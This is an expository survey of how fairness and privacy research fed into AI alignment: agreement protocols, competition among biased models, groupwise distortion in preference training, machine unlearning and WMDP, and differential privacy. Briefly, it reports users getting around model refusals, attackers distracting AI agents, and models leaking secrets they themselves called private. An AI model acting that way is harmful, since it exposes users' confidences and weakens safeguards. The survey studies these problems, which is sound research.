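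The definition allows a group to be any set of cases that a computer can pick out, not only people who share a race or a sex. Researchers noticed this early, and multicalibration has since spread to several fields, including alignment. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) lists uses in ranking, survival analysis and the detection of false statements by language models, where the groups are clusters of similar text or labels assigned by another model. *MCGrad* (2025), which presents a version already running in a large commercial system, notes that multicalibration began in algorithmic fairness but that "its significance extends far beyond it".

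### Agreement between a doctor and a model

The Penn group took its first step in this direction with *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), which describes a doctor who uses a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor should sometimes overrule it because she knows things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Collina and colleagues designed a conversation between the doctor and the model so that she would not have to choose between following the model and ignoring it.

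A new patient arrives each day. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until two successive numbers are within ε of each other. Then both learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient. The main requirement, which Collina and colleagues call conversation calibration, is that each side's predictions be accurate given what the other side has just said. Take all the days on which the doctor said 40% and the model answered 60% in a given round. Sixty per cent of those patients must turn out to have the disease. In the notation used above, with p for the model's prediction and q for the doctor's previous one,

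E[y | p = v and q = v′] = v

for every pair of values v and v′. This is the multicalibration condition, with "x is in g" replaced by "the doctor has just said v′".

The new version is easier in one respect. An applicant can belong to many groups at once, but the doctor's last message is a single number, so the groups it defines never overlap and simple algorithms are enough. The groups overlap again when more people join the conversation, because someone then has to be calibrated against each of the others.

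If both sides meet the requirement, they agree to within ε on a fraction 1 − δ of days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, they come within 10 percentage points of each other on at least 90% of days, within 1,000 rounds.

The reason is similar to why the multicalibration algorithm stops. Suppose again that the doctor predicts 40%, the model predicts 60%, and 60% of such patients have the disease. The doctor's prediction has an average squared error of 0.28 and the model's has 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. A conversation continues only while the gap is larger than ε, so each extra round lowers the average squared error by more than ε² on the days that reach it. If the conversation lasted K rounds on more than a fraction δ of days, the average squared error over all days would fall by more than Kε²δ. That error starts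 at no more than 1, so K can't exceed 1/(ε²δ).

A thousand messages is more than any doctor would exchange with a computer about one patient, but the figure is a worst-case ceiling, and theorists like that it doesn't rise with the complexity of the medical facts. In a more practical version, the doctor and the model exchange only their recommended treatments, and stop when each one's choice is, by the other's estimate, within ε of the best. The ceiling falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the same settings, because progress is now measured by the benefit of the chosen treatment, which improves in steps of about ε instead of ε². The advantage grows with the number of outcomes to predict. With ten outcomes, exchanging every probability raises the ceiling to 10,000 rounds, while exchanging treatments leaves it at 100.

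Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions for ideal reasoners. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same assumptions and update them perfectly can't knowingly disagree. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that approximate agreement takes on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages. Perfect updating is often more than any computer or doctor can do. Collina and colleagues got the same bound from a much weaker assumption, and gave an efficient way to make any existing model satisfy its half of that assumption.

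A program can correct its own record of predictions, but the method doesn't make the doctor conversation-calibrated. It also requires honest participants and long-run feedback about outcomes, and agreement between the doctor and the program doesn't guarantee that they have used all the information they have between them.

An experiment by a separate research team gives some idea of how much people gain in practice. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, had already used a person's opinion in place of group membership. They showed that even a perfectly calibrated AI can mislead a sensible user. When the AI predicts 70%, that may be right on average but too low when the user is already confident and too high otherwise. Multicalibrating the AI's predictions with respect to the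 user's confidence fixes the problem. They called the resulting property "human-alignment", but it concerns whether the AI's probabilities fit with the user's, not what the AI's goals are.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested this with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw an AI's estimate, and could then change their guess. In the condition where the AI's estimates fitted the players' confidence worst, multicalibration cut the largest mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12. Players then made the best available guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The card game also involved far simpler information than decisions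 in a clinic do.

The abstract of "Tractable Agreement Protocols" mentions neither fairness nor alignment, but within about a year the Penn group was citing the paper as one of several recent ones "with alignment motivations". In its acknowledgements, Collina and colleagues had already thanked the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, two NSF grants (one with the "FAI" prefix of the Fairness in AI programme), the Hans Sigrist Prize, and an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant. They didn't say which money paid for which part of the work. The list shows that one project could draw on fairness and alignment funds together, but not whether the alignment grant changed what they studied.

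### Competition between misaligned models

In the next paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which first appeared in 2025, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether people need a well-aligned model or whether several badly aligned ones could serve them just as well. Part of their motivation was that a company may not want to align its model with its users, a problem that better training methods wouldn't solve.

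In their example, the doctor can now choose among models from rival drug makers. Each model gives sound advice, except that it favours its owner's drug. If the true value of drug X to a patient is 0.6 and that of drug Y is 0.5, the model owned by X's maker might act as if the values were 0.8 and 0.3, and the model owned by Y's maker as if they were 0.4 and 0.7. Neither model can be trusted, but their values average to exactly 0.6 and 0.5. The biases cancel because each model overrates its owner's drug and underrates the rival's by the same amount, 0.2.

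The general condition is that the user's utility function lies near the convex hull of the providers' utility functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁, …, U_k be the corresponding values for k providers. There must be weights w₁, …, w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

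|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Adding a provider never makes this condition harder to satisfy, because the new provider can be given zero weight. Collina and colleagues also argued that the condition might hold because several developers may all aim at the user's values but err in different directions, so their errors should largely average out. They allowed that the strategic players could themselves be AI systems that train other systems, which brings the paper close to the narrow sense of AI safety.

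The condition fails when the biases are shared. Suppose physiotherapy is the best treatment, with a value of 0.7, but both drug makers' models value it at 0.2. Any average of the two models also values it at 0.2, and ε can't be lower than 0.25. The result depends heavily on developers' errors pointing in different directions, but developers who train on similar data with similar methods may well make similar mistakes.

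Collina and colleagues argue that competition between providers can help a doctor who can't compute the helpful average. Each provider commits to a model, and the user compares them all and uses only the one that will serve her best. The providers she rejects still care what she does, just as a drug company cares what a doctor prescribes no matter who made the software. They show that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. If utility runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05 and perfect alignment would be worth 0.9 to her, she gets at least 0.8.

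Suppose the user would prefer the outcome with a perfectly aligned model by more than 2ε. Any provider could win her over by offering such a model, but because this is an equilibrium, none of them wants to. Every provider therefore likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one, so any weighted average of their utilities is at least as high under the present outcome. But one of those averages matches the user's own utility to within ε. Even with an error of ε on each outcome, that average must be higher under the aligned one, which is a contradiction. In the drug example, if X's maker were winning with a model that pushed X on everyone, Y's maker would do better to offer an honest model.

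When physiotherapy is included, the same theorem allows the user to lose up to 0.5, half of the whole scale. It also doesn't cover providers who collude, because this kind of equilibrium only accounts for one provider changing course at a time. Two further theorems cover a user who consults all the models together, but they need extra assumptions about what she could learn from those models.

Most of the experiments tested whether a weighted average of imperfectly aligned AIs can come close to a user's values. For the ETHICS dataset of moral scenarios, Collina and colleagues represented the user's values with ratings from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they asked to rate 1,000 actions as an ordinary person with common sense. They produced 100 rewordings of the prompt and treated each as a separate, imperfectly aligned AI. On scenarios not used to fit the weights, the best weighted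 combination had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI. They repeated the test on films from the MovieLens dataset, with average human ratings as the target. There the error was 71% lower when the weights had to add up to 1 and 75% lower when they only had to be non-negative. An unweighted average did badly on both datasets, and for films it was worse than the best single AI.

These are large improvements, but somebody who already knew the right answers chose the weights. On ETHICS, the "human" was a language model with the original prompt, and the other AIs were the same model with reworded prompts, so it isn't very surprising that a mixture came close. The film results and a test on real opinion polls are better evidence, because people supplied the targets. In the polls, weighted combinations of nine language models matched individual respondents more closely than the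 best single model did.

Only the final set of simulations included competition, with up to six providers and up to nine actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

Collina and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was "highly stylized". It assumes that providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she is told. It also assumes that a model stays fixed after release, which will be less realistic as AI agents remember more and adapt to their users. Finally, it gives all users the same utility function. A market that serves a typical user perfectly may therefore serve an unusual one badly, which is the same kind of failure that group B's borrowers faced.

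They acknowledged funding from NSF (including its graduate fellowship programme), the Simons Foundation, and the UK AI Security Institute, under its former name. They no longer listed OpenAI or the Fairness in AI grant.

### Users who want different things

The group took up the single-user problem almost immediately. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, allowed each user a different utility function and found that the result depends on whether every provider can offer each user a separate model. If so, then under a version of the convex-hull condition, each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the providers have. If a provider must offer everyone the same model, this guarantee can fail completely. They constructed an equilibrium in which the models give users almost no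 useful information, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to prevent some users from acting on it.

They tested the conditions on opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition, which is enough when models are personalised, held fairly well, and the fit improved as they added providers. A stronger condition, used for shared models, had errors about 40% larger. Some demographic groups were harder to match than others, which would interest a fairness researcher.

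Privacy researchers would also notice a drawback of personalisation. A provider has to know something about a person to tailor a model to them, and the paper mentions chatbots that remember past conversations or profile people from their browsing history. Profiling may do the most harm to the same people who would benefit most from a tailored model. Anonymous access protects them from profiling, but the guarantee no longer holds when users are anonymous.

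A more direct route from fairness to alignment begins with how language models are trained. Developers commonly show people two responses, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. These comparisons record which response each person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 60 people rate response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while 40 others rate A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for their preferred response, A wins by 60 to 40. But total satisfaction is 36 with A and 70 with B. Economists call the ratio between the best possible total and the one achieved the distortion, here 70/36, or about 1.9.

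Real choices are less consistent than this, which helps. People with a slight preference often pick the other option, whereas people with a strong one rarely do. Let β measure how reliably choices follow preferences. In the standard Bradley–Terry model with β = 4, the lukewarm majority would choose A only about 60% of the time and the minority almost never, so B would win about 63% of all comparisons. In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved that one existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), keeps distortion below

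(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

given enough data, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The limit is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. It applies to the population as a whole, however, and a model can meet it while serving some groups very badly.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the limit to every group in a list chosen in advance. They traced the idea to 2018, when researchers on subgroup fairness pointed out that good results for broad demographic groups can hide large errors within smaller ones. Overlap between groups is again the main difficulty. A developer could train separately for women and for people over 45, but a woman of 50 belongs to both groups and can receive only one response. Training separately for every combination of ten groups could mean 1,024 training problems, most with very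 little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping one candidate policy for each group, blending the candidates for all the groups a user belongs to, and adjusting them after each comparison.

The amount of data this requires grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. All else being equal, giving a group that makes up 1% of users the same guarantee as a group that makes up 10% takes ten times as many comparisons in total, so small minorities get the guarantee later.

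In their main experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person. They looked at everyone together and at five subgroups: people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their own knowledge of coffee as low to middling, parents, and people who work from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. NLHF is optimal for the population as a whole, but it did worse for its worst-served group than offering all four coffees at random, which would have scored 1.12. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the figures were 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with NLHF.

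The size of these gains probably depends on how the groups were picked. Brodkey and colleagues chose several of them because their tastes differed from the majority's, and had explored the coffee data before settling on the final list. They also noted that they hadn't compared their method with others that take groups into account, and that choosing between four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer to an arbitrary question. The main results assume perfectly consistent choices, where the theorem gives no guarantee, although the advantage was similar at β = 4.

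In the acknowledgements, Roth thanks the Simons fairness collaboration and NSF but no safety funder, even though the paper has "alignment" in its title and is about how to train language models.

### What carried over

The agreement protocols use the mathematics of multicalibration almost unchanged, and the work on preferences draws on the concern for overlapping groups. "Emergent Alignment via Competition" draws much less on fairness theory. Its main tools come from economics, especially the theory of how an informed party persuades an uninformed one, and it uses the agreement results for only one of its theorems. Roth has worked on game theory since at least 2008, so one could just as well call this paper a continuation of that work.

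Disadvantaged groups are mostly no longer the subject of this research. In the agreement protocols, a "group" is a set of days on which a doctor said the same thing. In one of the experiments on competition, marginalised people are the concern of one character, a "social justice advocate", whose moral ratings are mixed with those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst. The two papers on conflicting preferences do study demographic groups, and age and sex are both familiar categories in discrimination law. But Brodkey and colleagues selected groups by how far their tastes differed from the average, and a group can have unusual tastes without being disadvantaged.

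Their guarantee also compares each group only with the best that a single policy could do for that group. If the best available response is worth 0.9 to one group and 0.4 to another, a model that delivers both has a distortion of 1 for each, and the gap between them doesn't affect the distortion. Multicalibration also allows such gaps, as the bank's 0.9 and 0.5 show. But a lending prediction affects whether somebody gets a loan, while the newer work measures how satisfied people are with a response. A theorist would need further argument to show that a gap in satisfaction is discrimination.

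Roth has partly explained why this mathematics is timely. In the abstract of a May 2026 lecture at MIT, *Calibration in the Age of AI*, Roth called calibration "a trustworthy interface between prediction and decision making" and wrote that it was becoming more important and interesting as AI agents became common. Roth didn't present alignment there as a replacement for fairness. Roth's university page, *Aaron Roth*, still lists private data analysis and fairness in machine learning among Roth's main interests, and doesn't list alignment. Roth's teaching has changed more visibly. Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* described Roth's advanced courses as covering "topics like fairness and privacy", and in autumn 2026 Roth is teaching "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment".

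The publications on Roth's page suggest that his subject began to change well before the alignment grants. Of the 20 most recent titles, four include "alignment", five include "multicalibration" and none includes "fairness". The last title with "fairness" in it is from 2018. In between are several papers on uncertainty and prediction, including one from 2021 that applies multicalibration to "uncertainty estimation". The list is a selection, and titles are only a rough guide to what papers are about. Still, Roth and colleagues had been using multicalibration for purposes other than fairness for at least two years when OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants in late 2023.

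## How did privacy research become safety research?

In December 2024 CIFAR named Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto privacy researcher, and Catherine Régis, a legal scholar, co-directors of its new AI safety programme. *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024) is an interview with them both. When CIFAR asked about his own safety work, Papernot said that his group studies the limitations of AI algorithms to design systems that are more robust, private, fair and transparent, and pays particular attention to how systems perform under attack. For example, he said, research on privacy had led the group to machine unlearning, or "how to remove data from AI systems".

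Papernot treated privacy as part of safety in the broad sense, and did not mention misalignment or loss of control. His account fits the dates, since he co-wrote a paper on unlearning five years before the appointment. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports him, still lists private learning and unlearning among his group's recent projects in its profile, *Nicolas Papernot*. The profile also describes his more ambitious aim of combining AI with cryptography so that regulators can check whether models meet agreed standards, which could lay the foundations for "verifiable AI treaties".

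Unlearning spread well beyond Papernot's group. Safety researchers adopted the word, but they used it for a different task.

### Deleting one person's data

Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but a model already trained on that row may have memorised it.

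Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, a team that included Papernot, set a strict standard for fixing this. Training involves a lot of chance, so a company that trains twice on the same data will usually get two different models. They therefore compared the whole range of models that training could produce. Let D be a dataset and d one person's record. A company trains on D and d together, and then unlearns d. It has succeeded if

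distribution of models after unlearning d = distribution of models trained on D alone.

Someone who examined the finished model would then have no way to tell whether the company had ever used the record.

The simplest way to meet this standard is to throw the model away and train a new one without the record, but this takes a lot of computation if requests keep arriving. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining by dividing the data into shards. Suppose a hospital splits 100,000 patient records into 20 shards of 5,000, trains a separate model on each shard, and has the 20 models vote on every prediction. If a patient asks for deletion, the hospital retrains one model on the remaining 4,999 records in its shard, about a twentieth of the full data. The other 19 models can stay as they are because they were never trained on the record. The hospital can save more time by training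 each model on its shard one slice at a time and keeping a copy of the model before each new slice. It can then restart from the last copy made before the patient's record was used.

The speedup shrinks when many people request deletion at once, because their records are in different shards. Eight simultaneous requests will affect about seven of the 20 shards on average. In one experiment with 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition test, the method handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model had too few examples to learn from. Starting from models that had already learned a related task reduced that loss to about two points.

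A developer also has to plan for sharding before training begins. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) noted that sharding can't be applied to a language model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model so that it is provably close to a retrained one, but researchers developed nearly all of these for simpler systems than language models.

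### Suppressing dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed the risk that language models might help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can often get around the refusals. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model without the dangerous knowledge would have nothing to reveal even if its refusals failed.

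Li and colleagues first described WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. More recent papers use a smaller set, with about 3,700 questions according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote "proxy" questions about neighbouring knowledge, such as the background a person would need first, and removed anything they considered too sensitive.

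Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method. They measured how a model's internal activity differed when a prompt described it as a novice in a dangerous subject and when the prompt described it as an expert. They then trained the model so that text on the subject pushed its activity in the novice direction, while ordinary encyclopaedia text left the activity as it was. The training minimised

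total loss = forgetting loss + α × retention loss,

where a larger α puts more weight on keeping the model's other abilities.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% afterwards. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The biology score of a larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its general knowledge score fell by about four points.

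The losses were much greater in subjects close to the targets. After unlearning, the models did badly on introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage. They suggested that companies could give the public an unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists, use the original.

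Nobody had a list of records to delete. Li and colleagues collected biology papers and computer code to represent the dangerous subjects, but did not try to find every document from which the models had learned about them. No model trained without those documents existed for comparison, so they relied mainly on test scores. They also looked for traces of the knowledge inside the models, doing only slightly better than chance, and tested the models on 122 especially sensitive questions that they had kept private. The private scores were similar to the public ones, which is good evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for the sensitive ones. But a low score does not show that a model resembles one that never saw the material, because models can fail a test for other reasons.

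The goal of unlearning had therefore changed from honouring a person's request to preventing misuse, and the method had changed too, although researchers still used the same name.

### Removal and suppression

Several privacy researchers thought the shared name was causing confusion. Bogen and a large group of computer scientists and lawyers distinguished removal, which takes particular data out of a model's training, from suppression, which makes a model less likely to produce particular outputs. The group included Papernot and Solon Barocas, who had helped organise the first fairness workshop in 2014.

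A developer can remove information from a model or suppress it in the model's output, and can achieve either one without the other. Bogen and colleagues described an image generator whose developers had trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the data contained people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. In the opposite case, a filter can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address while the address remains in the model. That might satisfy a user worried about exposure, but probably not a law that required the company to remove the data.

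Removing dangerous knowledge is more fundamentally difficult because a model may assemble it from many sources. A developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but knowing how to make a toxic molecule is a general ability, and there is no obvious place to draw the line around the documents that contribute to it. A developer who removes too few leaves the ability in place, and removing too many also takes away useful science. Suppression can target the ability directly, but Bogen and colleagues wrote that it arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and that suppression methods "bear more resemblance to alignment techniques". They expected both approaches to remain imperfect, and advised policymakers to judge them as reasonable efforts instead of guarantees.

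Safety researchers had similar doubts. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included people from Oxford, MIT and the UK's AI safety institute, argued that unlearning is much better suited to removing data than to controlling what a model can do. The effect of a single record is relatively easy to identify. General knowledge is harder to identify because a model picks it up from many records. Abilities that come from combining several kinds of harmless knowledge are the hardest, since a model that has lost a dangerous fact may still be able to work it out.

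Barez and colleagues also warned that unlearning could weaken other safety measures. A model that knows nothing about security flaws can't help an attacker exploit them, but it may also fail to notice them in code it writes for an honest customer. Repeated unlearning is also difficult, because each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have damaged. Barez and colleagues called privacy and legal compliance the "most viable application" of unlearning.

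However, privacy is only the easier case. Barez and colleagues noted that the law treats data as either deleted or not deleted, whereas existing checks can only estimate how likely it is that a model has forgotten something. Bogen and colleagues asked what a company should do if a woman wants her pictures removed from an image generator. It would have to decide whether to delete family photographs that include her relatives, or a stranger's holiday picture with her in the background.

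Li and colleagues could accept most of these objections. They had described unlearning as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution" and had themselves reported that it made models worse at neighbouring subjects. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far developers and governments should rely on unlearning. A method that makes a model less useful to an unskilled attacker may be worth having even if it fails against a skilled one, but a regulator would be unwise to treat a low WMDP score as proof that the model no longer has the knowledge.

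The argument continued in 2026, when Yoon, Jun and No proposed in *Position* that researchers use "machine unlearning" only for the deletion of specified data, and judge it by comparing the resulting model with one retrained without that data. By this definition, the WMDP benchmark measures suppression rather than unlearning.

The two meanings can even require opposite results. Suppose a developer has to delete one paper, but ten other papers that the developer may keep contain the same dangerous fact. A model retrained without the first paper would still learn the fact from the others, so a correctly unlearned model should retain it. Someone trying to prevent misuse would consider that a failure. A model that refuses every question about the subject would satisfy them, but it would behave nothing like the retrained model.

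Yoon and colleagues gave another example, in which a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission. If the company later makes the model refuse the same problems, many tests would indicate that the model had forgotten them. But the model may keep a general skill at mathematics that it learned from the solutions. Under the strict definition, it should lose any part of that skill that a model retrained without the solutions would lack.

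There are reasonable arguments against such a strict definition. In many products it is enough that users can't get the information, and retraining a large model to make the comparison may cost far too much. Yoon and colleagues replied that researchers can't claim a method meets a standard just because the standard is too expensive to test. They suggested using the best available substitute for the retrained model, such as a copy of the original from before it saw the data, or calling the work something else. They would also accept separate terms for "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", as long as researchers supported each with the right evidence.

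Safety researchers still use the term "unlearning" and are trying to make its effects last. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods can fail after routine processing of a model, and calls durable removal of hazardous knowledge a "safety-critical requirement". *RepSelect* (2026) aims to reduce the risk that models retain such knowledge, and uses WMDP as one of its tests. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded one of *RepSelect*'s three authors.

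### Why differential privacy does not solve the problem

Differential privacy doesn't offer a more rigorous way to keep dangerous facts out of a model. It is designed to limit how much any one record can affect the model, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in many records.

Bourtoule and colleagues explained why differential privacy can't replace unlearning, even for a single record. If the privacy parameter ε is above zero, the record may still have a small influence on the model, but deletion requires it to have none. Setting ε to zero would remove the influence of every record, so the model would learn nothing from its data.

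Dangerous knowledge has the additional problem that it usually appears in many records. Suppose that k documents contain a fact. Let D₀ be the dataset with none of these documents, D₁ the dataset with one of them, and so on up to D_k. Each step adds one record, so with δ equal to zero the definition allows the probability of any set of outputs S to grow by at most a factor of e^ε at each step. Taking the steps one after another gives

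Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one document, 148 for five, 22,000 for ten and 485 million for 20. If a model trained without any of the 20 documents had a one in 485 million chance of revealing the fact, the guarantee would allow a model trained on all of them to reveal it every time, so it sets no useful limit. A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further, because δ also grows with the number of documents. For 20 documents it is multiplied by about 282 million, so a δ of one in a million would become 282, and a probability can't exceed 1.

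A developer could reduce ε to 0.05, which would bring the factor for 20 documents back to 2.7. But the same ε applies to all the data, so a medical treatment that appeared in only 20 documents would become just as hard to learn as the dangerous fact. Dangerous facts that appear in hundreds of documents would need a still smaller ε, and the model would then learn even less about everything.

The definition of differential privacy separates information that depends on one record from information that many records share, regardless of whether it is harmful or useful. Niloofar Mireshghallah, a computer scientist who works on privacy and language models and who co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues, illustrated this in *Differential Privacy* with four short medical notes. Two of the notes mentioned that the hospital's only CT scanner was broken, and one mentioned that a lumbar puncture requires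 local anaesthetic. In her example, a private model trained on the notes writes new ones that repeat the detail about the scanner, which could identify the hospital. It drops the harmless and useful fact about the anaesthetic because only one note contained it. Mireshghallah concluded that differential privacy is good at producing private statistics from tables of independent records but is not a tool for finding and removing sensitive passages.

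A statistician wants to preserve such shared patterns, but a developer who wants a model to lack information that many people have written down needs a different tool.

### Private alignment training

Privacy researchers have also applied differential privacy to alignment training. This training uses people's own instructions, so a model might later repeat something a user typed in confidence. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether developers could do this training with a differential privacy guarantee.

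The training has three stages. A developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Next, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how much people will like a response. Finally, the developer has the first model generate new responses and adjusts it to get higher scores from the reward model. Wu and colleagues made every stage private by limiting how far any single example could change the model and adding random noise to each update.

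The middle stage has to be private even though users never see the reward model. Otherwise every update in the last stage would depend on the full set of people's comparisons, and the standard privacy-loss calculation would no longer work. If the reward model is private, the developer can use it freely, because later processing can't weaken the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues assumed that each person contributes data to only one of the three stages, so the whole process has the same ε as each stage. If somebody contributed to all three with ε = 4 each time, adding up the losses would give 12, although more careful accounting can give a lower total. At 12, the factor in the guarantee would rise from about 55 to about 163,000. The assumption matters in practice because people who use a chatbot every day could easily supply data for several stages.

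In their main example, Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to finish film reviews in a positive tone. Another model scored the results, so this test needed no human comparisons and skipped the middle stage. The largest version scored −0.24 before training, 3.20 after private training with ε = 4, and 3.32 after training without privacy. At ε = 1 it scored only 0.71, while a medium-sized version scored 2.39. Wu and colleagues expected private alignment to become easier as models improve. Larger models did generally have a better trade-off between privacy and performance, but the result at ε = 1 is a clear exception. They also tested the approach on summaries of online posts, using human preferences.

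Wu and colleagues were still working on privacy. They adapted an existing privacy method to a new kind of training called "alignment." Their guarantee protects the people who supply the data, but it doesn't improve the reward. A developer could use the same procedure to train a model to write insulting reviews, with the same privacy guarantee. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) later addressed the same problem.

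### AI agents that hold private information

Some privacy researchers now think training data is the wrong thing to worry about. In December 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit that runs alignment workshops, published talks by two of them.

Kamalika Chaudhuri's *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (2025) described how privacy research had changed in ten years. In 2015 researchers used methods such as differential privacy to stop models from revealing their training data. By 2025 people were giving AI agents direct access to their email and asking them to carry out tasks. Chaudhuri wanted agents to use only the personal information that a task requires. An agent should use someone's social security number to file a tax return, for example, but not to claim travel expenses. Her team built a test for this and found that agents leaked a good deal of irrelevant sensitive information.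 Adding instructions to protect privacy didn't help much.

In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) put the case more strongly and offered to bet that memorised training data would not be the main source of privacy risks. Her example was a live OpenAI demonstration in December 2024, in which the presenters asked ChatGPT to write the email for a secret gift exchange. The email reminded everyone to keep their gifts a surprise, but it also told them who was giving what to whom.

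Adding noise during training could not have prevented this, because the presenters had just given ChatGPT the information. Mireshghallah relied instead on contextual integrity, a theory from the philosophy of privacy in which whether information is private depends on who receives it and for what purpose. For example, a patient's medical record is private from her employer but not from her doctor.

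About a year before the demonstration, Mireshghallah and her colleagues had released a test of this ability called ConfAIde. In one kind of task, a model reads the record of a meeting and assigns jobs to the people involved. A model that fails may remind Alice to attend her own surprise party. GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 22% of the time. In half of the failures, the model stated that the information was private and revealed it anyway. In another 38%, it misjudged what the other person already knew. In a separate test, the leak rate of models with access to stored information about a person rose from zero to 20% over 50 requests.

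Both GPT models are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. Mireshghallah argued that better models wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because scores on coding and mathematics had risen quickly while scores on ConfAIde and other tests of social reasoning had stayed almost flat. But the fall from 95% to 22% was a large improvement between two generations, so her argument depends on the slower progress since then. Chaudhuri gave a different reason to expect trouble from better agents. In her team's security tests, attackers could distract agents from their tasks but could rarely get them to complete the attack. She called this "security by incompetence", and agents have become much more competent since her talk.

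This research still aims to protect personal information, but the method is new. Chaudhuri and Mireshghallah test how an agent behaves instead of proving a limit on what a model can reveal about its training data. The alignment label came mainly from the event where they spoke. Neither speaker used the word "alignment" in her talk. Mireshghallah had given a talk with the same title at a machine learning workshop on AI agents in July 2025, and she introduced another version at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, as "a security in ML talk".

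The label suits the problem quite well, though. An agent that spoils a surprise party has done something its user didn't want, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues meant in 2016 by an "accident". *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025) proposes that agents learn how much privacy each user wants, and treats this as an alignment problem because an agent doesn't know the user's preferences at the start. Under this proposal, an agent would have to learn more about people to protect their privacy.

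### A privacy theorist's alignment grant

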